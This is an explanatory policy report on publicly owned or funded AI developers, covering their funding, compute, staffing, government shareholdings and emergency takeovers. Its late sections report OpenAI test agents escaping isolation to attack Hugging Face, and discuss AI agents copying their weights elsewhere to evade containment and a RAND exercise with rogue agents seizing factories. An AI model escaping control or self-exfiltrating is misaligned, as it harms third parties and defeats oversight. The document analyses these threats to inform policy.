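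All members would share the benefits, but not necessarily the models. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific discoveries, such as medical treatments, which MAGIC would check for danger before release. Even researchers from member countries might not see MAGIC's methods, because a technique for making small models safer and more capable could also strengthen large ones. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that so much secrecy could slow research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They do not try to show that states would agree to the ban.

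### Where the designs conflict

Several entries below depend on details that a law, contract or treaty would have to settle. The CERN row assumes that an AI laboratory would copy CERN's rules.

| Design | Who pays | Who decides | Who runs it | Who may use the models | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public option | Taxpayers | US government and Congress | Government staff | Public agencies and public-interest users | The government; publication left open |
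| Contractor-operated laboratory | Taxpayers | Energy Department and Congress | A company, university or other non-profit | Whoever the department admits | The laboratory, under its contract |
| Canadian public model | Canadian taxpayers | Public institutions | Universities and public agencies | Anyone | Anyone who downloads them |
| Airbus for AI | Governments, investors, customers | Voting rules left open | A joint company and national bodies | Customers, perhaps with a cheap universal service | The joint company; national bodies hold their own versions |
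| CERN for AI | Member states, by income | Member states, one vote each | An international research staff | Researchers everywhere | Anyone, if publication includes the weights |
| US-led partnership | US, allies, companies | US government, after consulting allies | Private contractors under US security | Users in member countries | The US-based project; perhaps licensed bodies |
| Intelsat for AGI | Members, by shareholding | Members, by shareholding, with extra rules for major decisions | Contracted AI companies | Members; limited service for co-operating countries | Founders, in encrypted parts |
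| MAGIC | Member states | Member states, under a treaty | An international staff | Its own staff; members share checked results | MAGIC alone |

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later withdraw them. Publication protects the public against a later government that wants to sell the model or close the service, since people would already have copies. But those copies would also remain in use if researchers later found that the model could help someone make a weapon. Running the model centrally at cost would provide affordable access without this danger, but users would depend on the state to keep the service open.

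This matters less if companies have already published an equally capable model, because one more open model then adds little risk. A public developer could therefore publish its older models and guard its newest one, though the public would then get open access only to technology that others had overtaken. The Airbus plan falls between publishing a model and guarding it. National bodies would normally need a copy of the shared model to adapt it, so the weights would be in at least as many places as there were partners, and security would be only as good as the least careful partner's.

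Equal votes suit countries of roughly similar strength. The members of an Airbus for AI could accept equal votes more easily than the United States could, because none of them could build a frontier model alone at acceptable cost. American negotiators in the 1960s kept the Intelsat talks away from the United Nations partly because they expected developing countries to demand one vote each. Weighting votes by contribution makes American membership more likely, but it leaves out most of the people AGI would affect. Forethought concedes that its list of founders is unjust to those people and defends the list only on the grounds that it is feasible.

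Rules on access matter most under a monopoly, because users have no equally capable rival to turn to. Under MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI, a refusal of access would apply to everyone who had no vote. No outside laboratory could legally train a comparable model to check the developer's claims about safety.

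## Could a public or non-profit developer keep up?

Whatever its structure, a public developer needs a model good enough that people will choose it or a government can rely on it. Universities, non-profits and state-backed institutes have built several general-purpose language models, but none is a frontier model. The most obvious obstacle is money. Anthropic alone owes about $71 billion in the year to September 2027, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The United States, Canada and the European Union have planned far less spending on their public programmes.

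### What such bodies have built

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes its models' weights along with the training data, the code and copies of the model from different stages of training. *Olmo 3* introduced Ai2's main family of language models in November 2025, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). *Introducing Olmicro* followed a year later with five much smaller models, of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 built these for researchers who want to study how a model learns but have little computing power, so their size doesn't show that Ai2 tried and failed to reach the frontier.

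The main version of Switzerland's Apertus is larger, with 70 billion parameters, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 1,000 languages. Shortly before Apertus was released, Tan and colleagues judged that national laboratories such as Switzerland's had found a few users in the public sector but could not compete with the leading developers.

The most ambitious recent attempt comes from the United Arab Emirates. On 3 September 2026, an institute at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released six models called K2 Horizon, according to *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) from the state news agency WAM. The largest model has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computing needed to train and run it. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) reports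 that four of the six models learned from the same 22 trillion tokens. The institute also used software to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens of training text.

Eric Xing, who founded the institute, told Reuters that he wanted the release to show that openness and competitive performance are compatible (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*). Cornelißen (2026) found in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training data was still missing the day after the launch, though Xing's November paper lists the data among the institute's releases.

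The largest K2 Horizon model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. That was 30 points above its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Four days later, Artificial Analysis changed the index and reported that the best private models scored 53 on the new version. The change may have affected every model's score, so the 47 and the 53 aren't directly comparable. The institute claims only that its model leads or matches strong open models of similar size.

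Training compute is another basis for comparison. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10^24 operations.

| Model | Active parameters | Training text | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2, 2025) | 32 billion | About 6 trillion tokens | 1 × 10^24 |
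| Apertus (Switzerland, 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 |
| K2 Horizon (UAE, 2026) | 23 billion | 22 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Not public | Not public | 20 × 10^24, on Belfield's estimate |

The K2 Horizon estimate assumes that the largest model is one of the four that share the 22 trillion tokens, and it leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic text. Even so, all three models probably took less compute than GPT-4, a private model released in March 2023. Training methods have improved since then, so the newer models gain more capability from each training operation than GPT-4 did.

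South Korea instead pays companies to build its national models. In August 2025 its government chose five teams, led by firms such as LG, SK Telecom and Naver, and offered them chips and data. It planned to drop the weaker teams at regular reviews and asked for models that perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best. The state pays part of the cost, but the companies employ the researchers and build the products.

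The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. Instead of competing with ChatGPT, it aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The system could estimate how likely another developer's AI agent is to cause harm, and block the agent's action if the risk is too high. This could cost much less than developing a full range of frontier products. But the system would have to predict the behavior of agents built with thousands of times more money, and their developers would have to agree to use it or be required to by law.

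### What the frontier costs

Anthropic had to disclose its accounts for its share sale in November 2026, so outsiders can now see what a frontier developer spends. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude cost at most $640 million.

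At that rate, a public developer would need about $12 billion a year for compute, plus salaries, to match Anthropic's research effort. A large state could pay this. Congress approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry in 2022.

But matching the first half of 2026 would not keep a public developer at the frontier for long, because Anthropic has ordered far more capacity for the years ahead. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reported that the company planned to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. It could not cancel about 80 per cent of that, or would owe it even if it did not use the computers. Anthropic's public filing in October left the table of obligations blank, and Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic filled in the table on 2 November, and the total was $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's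 *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

Anthropic's total payment commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030, and most of the rest by 2045. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) adds that Anthropic may pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals without fixed amounts.

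| Programme | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, compute bill | $8.95 billion | First half of 2026 | $17.9 billion |
| Anthropic, payments due | $70.7 billion | Year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| US National AI Research Resource, as proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion | Six years | $0.4 billion |
| EU gigafactories, as announced in 2025 | €20 billion | Several years | Depends on the schedule |
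| Canada, computing for AI | C$2 billion | Five years | C$0.4 billion |

The National AI Research Resource gives American academics access to computers, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. It has run as a pilot since January 2024. An official task force recommended $2.6 billion for it, but Congress has not voted that money. The European Commission wants up to five gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Many users would share the machines in both programmes, so no single team could use all of the compute for one model. Ai2's largest recent award, $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025, would cover less than a day of Anthropic's payments.

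A government could spend much more if it chose to. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that a US national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. The project would bring together the country's AI chips and spend as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did. The estimate covers chips, money and electricity, and assumes that the government can take over compute that private companies would otherwise use. It does not show that the project would find enough good researchers or use the compute well.

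### Why money may not be enough

Private developers do not rely only on investors' money to pay for all this. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Customers had paid for most of its spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running Claude for paying customers, and it could put much of that towards the next model.

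A public option that charged users only its running costs would have no surplus to spend on training, so taxpayers would have to pay for every training run, and the bill would grow each time private companies built a larger model. If the public developer charged commercial prices instead, it could pay for more of its own research, but it would give up low prices, one of the main reasons for having a public option.

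Altman told the New York Times in 2021 that OpenAI had looked for public money before it created its capped-profit company, when the sums were smaller, but "there was no interest" (quoted in Tan et al.).

A new public developer would also have to wait for compute. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and still has less than its customers want. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports the company's warning to investors that it competes for compute with larger technology companies, many of which own data centres and design their own chips. Most of the world's most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, mainly by one company, TSMC. Unless a government used its legal powers to get priority, even a generous budget would buy little compute in the first year.

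A public developer would also have difficulty signing long contracts. Anthropic has promised to pay Google until 2033 and Amazon until 2036, and must make up the difference if it uses less than it ordered. American agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet approved, and Congress usually approves it a year at a time. A supplier that has to build a data centre will prefer a customer who can sign for ten years. Congress could give a public developer long-term funding by law, as it has for some weapons programmes, but future legislators would then lose much of their power to stop the project by withholding money.

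States do have one financial advantage, which is that they can borrow more simply and cheaply. Anthropic relies on complicated and sometimes expensive credit, some of it from its own suppliers. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), citing Fortune, describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees part of the debt. In a separate deal, Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing notes to Broadcom that normally carry 9 per cent interest. The US government borrows at about half that rate, and lenders don't require a supplier to guarantee its debt.

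Private developers also depend on growth in a way that a state does not. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, more than twice its annual revenue at the pace of spring 2026. Anthropic could struggle to pay if demand grows more slowly than it expects, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, but grew more slowly in the third, to about $17 billion. A public developer with secure funding could continue through a slump, and might be able to buy chips and hire researchers for less. But legislators may be least willing to spend tens of billions on AI just after investors have lost money on it.

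A public or non-profit developer would also have to accept failed training runs. Anthropic tells investors that no training run is certain to succeed, though each can take months. A company can write off a failed run and start again, but the head of a public laboratory might have to explain it to a parliamentary committee.

### Who would build it

Sitaraman and Pascal expect government staff who believe in the mission to cost less than contractors. Glenn Lockwood, who worked on high-end government supercomputing before moving into the AI infrastructure business, responded to their proposal in 2024 in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He considers staffing the biggest hurdle. He argues that no experts at the frontier of AI are affordable, whatever their sense of mission, and that if a government trains its own, companies will offer them more and many will leave.

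A larger budget alone would not solve this, he argues, because good staff want competitive pay, a clear and compelling mission, and a workplace that supports its best performers. His essay is a set of sharp comments on another paper, without data on hiring, and he admits he is not an expert on AI or policy. But money does not guarantee a compelling mission or a supportive workplace.

A public developer would find it hard to match what frontier companies pay. The main US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Frontier companies also give their employees shares, which a public body cannot do. Companies and universities that run national laboratories under contract can pay more than the federal scale, but they can't offer shares in a fast-growing AI company either.

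The number of people involved is small, though. Paying 300 people $5 million each, roughly the core team that Aschenbrenner imagined, would cost a public developer $1.5 billion a year. That is about 2 per cent of what Anthropic owes its suppliers and landlords in the year to September 2027. The objection would be political, because each person would earn more than twelve times the president's salary. A government could avoid some of the embarrassment by having a contractor employ them, but it would then depend on the contractor's judgement.

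Hiring rules and security clearances would slow a government laboratory further. The US government took about 100 days on average to fill a job in 2023, and a clearance for highly secret work can take many more months. Clearances normally go only to citizens, but many leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. A laboratory that held the weights of a dangerous model would find it hard to do without clearances, though an open project like Apertus does not need them.

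The UAE's institute recruits where researchers already live, with offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. It released K2 Horizon about 16 months after it opened in May 2025. Evidently, a public body can build a capable team quickly if its government lets it hire abroad. This is weaker evidence of what an American or European agency could do, because it would have stricter rules on pay and nationality.

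AI is changing how many people a developer needs. According to Mint, Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. More code does not mean proportionally more progress, and both figures come from a company that sells coding tools. If the gains are even partly real, a public developer could manage with fewer engineers. But those gains require a strong model, so it would have to rent one from a private competitor or use its own weaker one. A private developer can use its newest model before anyone else can, so its lead may grow.

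### Following instead of leading

Tan and colleagues propose a joint company that would start by finding users for existing open models. They do not think a public developer should begin by training a leading model, whose cost they put at $2 billion in 2025. They also say that neither a $30 million public model nor a $500 million data centre can compete with the leaders.

Falling costs favour this approach. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of running a model that reaches a given score on a test had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. At the median rate, work that cost $100 one year would cost $2 the next. Prices continued to fall in 2026. Anthropic says that a task costs about 40 per cent less with its Opus 5.5 model than with Opus 5, released two months earlier.

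Those prices are for using a model. The cost of training one to a fixed level of performance has also fallen, but more slowly. Researchers at Epoch and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute required had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that waited two years could reach the same level with an eighth of the compute, though the leading developers would have improved their models by then.

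In 2026, Epoch put open-weight models, which anyone can download, only about four months behind the best private ones. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek built most of the open-weight models, so the figure reflects what well-funded private companies can do. A public developer that trained its own models on a smaller budget would probably be further behind.

A public or non-profit developer could narrow the gap by building on companies' models. Ai2 did this with DR Tulu 2, a model for long research tasks released on 1 December 2026. Ai2 trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to search for information and write reports. DR Tulu 2 can match the research skills of models about 100 times its size, according to Gigazine's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場* (2026). Search fees alone cost Ai2 about $5,000 for each training run of the previous version, because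 the model may search the web millions of times during training. For the new version, Ai2 collected relevant pages in advance and trained the model on those instead.

This is cheap, but it leaves the non-profit dependent on Alibaba. If the companies stopped publishing weights, a public follower could keep the models it had downloaded, but it would have to train the next generation from scratch. Another shortcut is to train a model on the answers of a stronger private one. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to do this, and a public body could hardly build its model by breaking a contract. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including other AI laboratories.

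A public developer that trails the leading companies also needs users. Tan and colleagues report that ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent even in France. They criticise states for paying for many models that hardly anyone uses. Governments could create some demand by using the public model in schools, courts and tax offices, where privacy and guaranteed continued service may matter more than the highest benchmark score.

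Being a few months or even a year behind the frontier is acceptable for several public aims. A free model that can translate a letter, explain a tax form or help a pupil with algebra is still useful after a better one appears.

Research may benefit even more, because scientists often need to see how a model developed, and the leading companies do not publish their training data. Ai2 reports that outside researchers have used its open models to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, and to trace where a model's reasoning ability came from. Such findings can also help developers of larger models, although some problems may appear only in systems more capable than any built by a developer behind the frontier.

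A public developer that trails private companies cannot control the most dangerous systems. If a private model is the first that can plan a serious cyberattack, the public developer will not have a comparable model to study for at least four months, and having a public developer does nothing to delay the private model's release. Its engineers could help a regulator test the private model, but the regulator would still need access to the model and the power to stop its release.

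## Would a government shareholding give the public control?

A government that can't build a leading model could own part of the companies that do. People who favour this want a share of the money AI makes, a say in how companies develop it, or both. Ordinary shares provide both, but a company can also issue shares that pay the government without giving it a vote, or a "golden share" that lets it veto decisions but earns nothing.

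The US government already has a stake of each kind. In August 2025 it agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for roughly 10 per cent of Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It took no seat on the board and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also holds a golden share in US Steel, which gives it more formal control over that company than it has over Intel, although its Intel shares are worth billions.

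### The Sanders plan

Senator Sanders wants a government shareholding to provide both money and control. His U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax on companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including model developers, chipmakers and owners of AI data centres. They would pay by issuing new shares to the state until it held 50 per cent of every class of share. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the state, so an investor who had owned 10 per cent would own 5. If the company later issued more shares, for instance to its staff, it would have to give the state an equal number. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the state would take half of the AI business only.

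A seven-member commission would manage the fund and cast its shareholder votes. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The commission would also choose directors for each company's board. These directors could put public safety, workers' welfare or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing.

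The idea of a tax paid in shares comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. They point out that technology companies often lose money and pay no income tax for years, but can issue shares at any time. They also expect an owner to learn more than a regulator and to act sooner. They did not intend the state to have a controlling stake. They left the rate open, and wanted Congress to levy the tax only once because even a low rate, applied every year, could eventually give the state control.

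Citizens could instead hold the shares directly. This would compensate them more visibly, but millions of small shareholders who seldom vote would have little influence, so a public fund is better if the aim is control.

Sanders released the text on 18 June 2026. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that it had no bill number yet and was unlikely to become law under the Republicans. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In December Sanders was focusing on existential risk and planned to reintroduce his bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*.

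### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, had recommended a milder plan, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI. OpenAI could donate shares to start the fund, which would pay citizens directly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.

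Altman's suggestion that each leading developer contribute a 5 per cent stake became public in July. It was modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* describes the talks as still "conceptual" and says the plan might need an act of Congress. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, a late November article about a possible government stake in Nvidia, mentioned the July proposal but no agreement with OpenAI.

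In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz oppose such a deal. They predict that private negotiations would produce non-voting shares or a contract for part of the revenue, which a later administration could cancel. They also suspect that the companies would expect lenient regulation in return. No terms are public, so these are guesses, but Altman has described the stake mainly as a way to share profits.

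### What would people receive?

Suppose the fund owned half of a group of companies worth $4 trillion, somewhat more than OpenAI and Anthropic are worth together. Anthropic passed $2 trillion when it listed, and investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A 5 per cent annual payout on the fund's $2 trillion share would come to $100 billion, or about $290 for each of 340 million people.

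| Holding | Value | Yearly payout at 5 per cent | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 |
| 5 per cent of companies worth $4 trillion | $200 billion | $10 billion | $29 |
| Half of companies worth $4 trillion | $2 trillion | $100 billion | $290 |
| The fund as Sanders's office estimates it | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |

The last row matches the more than $1,000 per person promised in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). A $7 trillion fund would need shares in companies worth $14 trillion in total, so most of its value would have to come from chipmakers, data centres and the AI businesses of large technology companies.

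The harder problem is turning shares into cash. The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies rarely pay dividends. The fund could use its votes to demand them, but private shareholders would receive the same amount per share. To pay the fund $100 billion, the companies would have to distribute $200 billion in total, almost three times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion that year, according to internal projections cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

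The fund could sell shares instead, but it would then lose votes. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50 per cent to 47.5 per cent after one year and to about 30 per cent after ten. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say a fund with such a large stake could sell shares regularly without losing influence. This is partly right, because a 30 per cent shareholder is still powerful in most companies, but the fund could no longer block an ordinary majority by itself. Their original article proposed that the fund keep its shares and borrow against them. Sanders's bill doesn't forbid sales, but it bars any payout that would require one.

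Payments would also vary from year to year. The bill lists Alaska's dividend as $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The value of the government's Intel shares fell from a peak of $61 billion to roughly $41 billion in a sell-off, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Taxpayers would not lose money they had put in, since the fund would get its AI shares free, but a smaller payment would affect people who had come to rely on it.

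### What would votes add?

With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholder votes, but it could not pass one alone. It would seldom need much support from other shareholders, because they rarely all vote the same way.

However, managers usually decide whether to release a model, under the board's supervision and without a shareholder vote. In the earlier example of a model that might help criminals attack hospitals' computers, the commission's directors, holding half the seats, could delay the release only if it needed the board's approval. If managers could release the model without that approval, a tied board could not order them to wait.

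The bill could also weaken the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic already have. The state would receive half of every class of shares, apparently including the special shares that let the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust choose directors. The commission would then have as many votes in those classes as the Foundation or the Trust, so neither could appoint directors against the commission's wishes, even if it was more cautious than the commission.

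Another clause bars the commission from using its votes in rival companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct. This is a sensible protection against a state-run cartel, because the fund would own half of each competitor. But Sanders also says the public must be able to slow AI down, and an agreement by all the companies to delay their next models would probably count as coordination. A law that applied to every developer could impose the same delay without breaching the clause.

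Governments can also put pressure on companies in which they own nothing. Days before announcing the government's stake in Intel, Trump called for the company's chief executive to resign. In November 2026 the White House helped get Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive of Nvidia, in which the government had no shares. A president's phone call to a director can stay private. Formal voting rights would at least leave a record, because Sanders's commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

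Avi-Yonah prefers a golden share in each leading AI company because he thinks regulation is the main benefit of state ownership. A well-drafted golden share could require the government's consent before a company released a dangerous model. It would solve the problem of the tied board, and the government would not need to own half of the company. But it would raise little or no money, and a law requiring approval before release could give the government the same veto.

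### Control through charters

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, has proposed a law of that kind. Under her National AI Charter Act, which she outlined on 1 October 2026, any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate. Smaller companies would need a charter from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that every charter would come up for renewal after ten years.

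The government would own no shares, but each company would have to reserve board seats for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. On a seven-member board like Anthropic's, the other four directors could outvote them. The three reserved directors would still learn what the company planned and could object early.

The government would have stronger powers as a regulator than on the company's board. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and safety inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. These powers are more useful for stopping a particular model than threatening not to renew the company's charter. Refusing renewal would be drastic, especially if hospitals and government offices relied on the company's models by then.

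Jayapal would also pay the public through "AI Bonds", funded by civil penalties and a tax on certain uses of data. These payments would not depend directly on AI companies' share prices. But a vote in Congress on each large company's charter would let politicians punish companies whose models they disliked, and would give companies a strong reason to lobby. The framework does not yet define an AI company, and Jayapal had not turned it into a bill by 28 November.

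### Owner and regulator at once

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that a state which profits from AI companies will start to protect them. To raise the value of its shares, it might weaken regulation, tolerate the exploitation of workers or suppress competition. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) likewise says that even a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest when it decided whether to limit a release on safety grounds.

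The government already has some of that interest, because it taxes profits. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker, who compares the 21 per cent corporate tax to a partnership between the government and the company. If a company makes $100 of taxable profit, the Treasury gets $21. If the government also owned 5 per cent of the shares, its claim would rise to about $25, and if it owned half, to $60.50. A small stake therefore adds little to the existing conflict, while Sanders's plan would nearly triple the government's interest. Share prices also react at once to a delayed release, long before it affects tax revenue.

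Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns shares in oil companies but has not, in their view, made them greener. The fund usually owns only a few per cent of a company, so this is weak evidence about what an owner of half could do. Senator Sanders's commission, unlike the fund, would not have to seek the highest return, though it would have to keep its finances sound. Pressure for higher returns would more likely come from voters, who might blame the commission if a safety delay reduced their yearly payment. But voters might also blame the government for any disaster caused by a company it partly owned, which would give the government a reason to be careful.

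Schneier and Nathan Sanders would therefore separate the two aims, using taxes to share the money and a public AI model to influence the industry. A tax on data centres' energy use, for example, would raise cash without the government having to sell shares. It would also give the government some interest in the industry's growth, and would not give it access to the companies' files.

Others fear that a state shareholder would interfere too much. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned of a "corporate-government fusion" that could lead to a Chinese-style social credit system. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* argues that a government which shares in profits will inevitably come to direct the companies. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a government can hold non-voting shares or promise to stay passive, as the US government did at Intel.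 But political direction is one of Senator Sanders's aims, so the dispute is over who would direct the companies.

His bill tries to limit partisanship by allowing no more than four of the seven commissioners to belong to one party and letting the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the leaders who supply the lists can both come from the same party, as they will in 2027, and they could fill the remaining seats with sympathetic independents.

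The owners could also go to court. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect them to argue that the tax takes their property. If a court agreed, the government would owe them the property's market value, which would be $2 trillion for a half stake in companies worth $4 trillion. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5 per cent, interest would cost $90 billion a year and leave $10 billion of the $100 billion payout, or about $29 per person.

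## What emergency could justify a takeover, and what would the state have to run?

A public shareholding works slowly, through commissioners, directors and votes. In an emergency, a government might have only days to act. It could order a developer to do one specific thing, such as switch off a model. It could also run the company temporarily or take ownership of it.

An order is enough if officials know what they want and can check that the company has done it. Temporary control is more useful when they can't list the necessary decisions in advance, or don't trust the managers to carry them out. This applies Hart and colleagues' point about incomplete contracts to a crisis. Ownership also brings profits, debts and the right to sell the company, which seldom matter in the first week of an emergency.

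### Agents outside their developer's control

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks on their own, could conduct cyberattacks. Agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

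Taking over OpenAI would have helped very little. Until 20 July, a government might not have known which company to take over. After that, the useful steps were to stop the agents, keep the records of what they had done and tell Hugging Face how the agents got in. A government could have ordered OpenAI to do all of this. A takeover would have been easier to justify if OpenAI had denied responsibility or restarted the same tests without fixing the problem.

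In a worse incident, agents might copy their weights onto other people's computers, where they could keep running after the state had seized every machine the developer used. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail once an AI system has gained control of significant resources. The state would then need help from cloud companies, internet providers and the owners of infected machines, and owning the developer would give it no power over them.

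*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which the research organisation RAND rehearsed such a crisis. Analysts and current and former officials played the president's national security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

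The players' plans depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They did not think they could do both. They also wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly, and expected to need AI companies' help because most of the experts work there. None of the seven capabilities that Smith and colleagues list requires the state to own an AI company. But the exercise was not designed to test takeovers, so this is only weak evidence against takeovers.

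### Stolen weights

A takeover to protect a model's weights would have to happen before a hostile state copies them, because seizing the developer afterward won't get them back. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that, without government assistance, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights. The government could warn the developer of planned attacks, vet its staff and guard its buildings. Private arms manufacturers already protect military secrets under government rules, so an order to secure the weights would usually be enough without a takeover, perhaps with government engineers on site to check compliance.

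If the managers refused to slow their work for security, the state could take control of the weights and leave the rest of the company alone. After a theft, the government would urgently need to warn the likely targets of attacks using the model. To do so, it would need the developer to share what it knows about the model's abilities, and it could also order the developer to do this.

### A model too dangerous for a private company

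Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, which is very good at finding flaws in software, from the general public and gave it to selected companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argues that a developer which does this has conceded the central premise of state control. The developer has conceded that somebody should control access, but the government can do that by order, as it did when it restricted Fable 5 without taking anything over.

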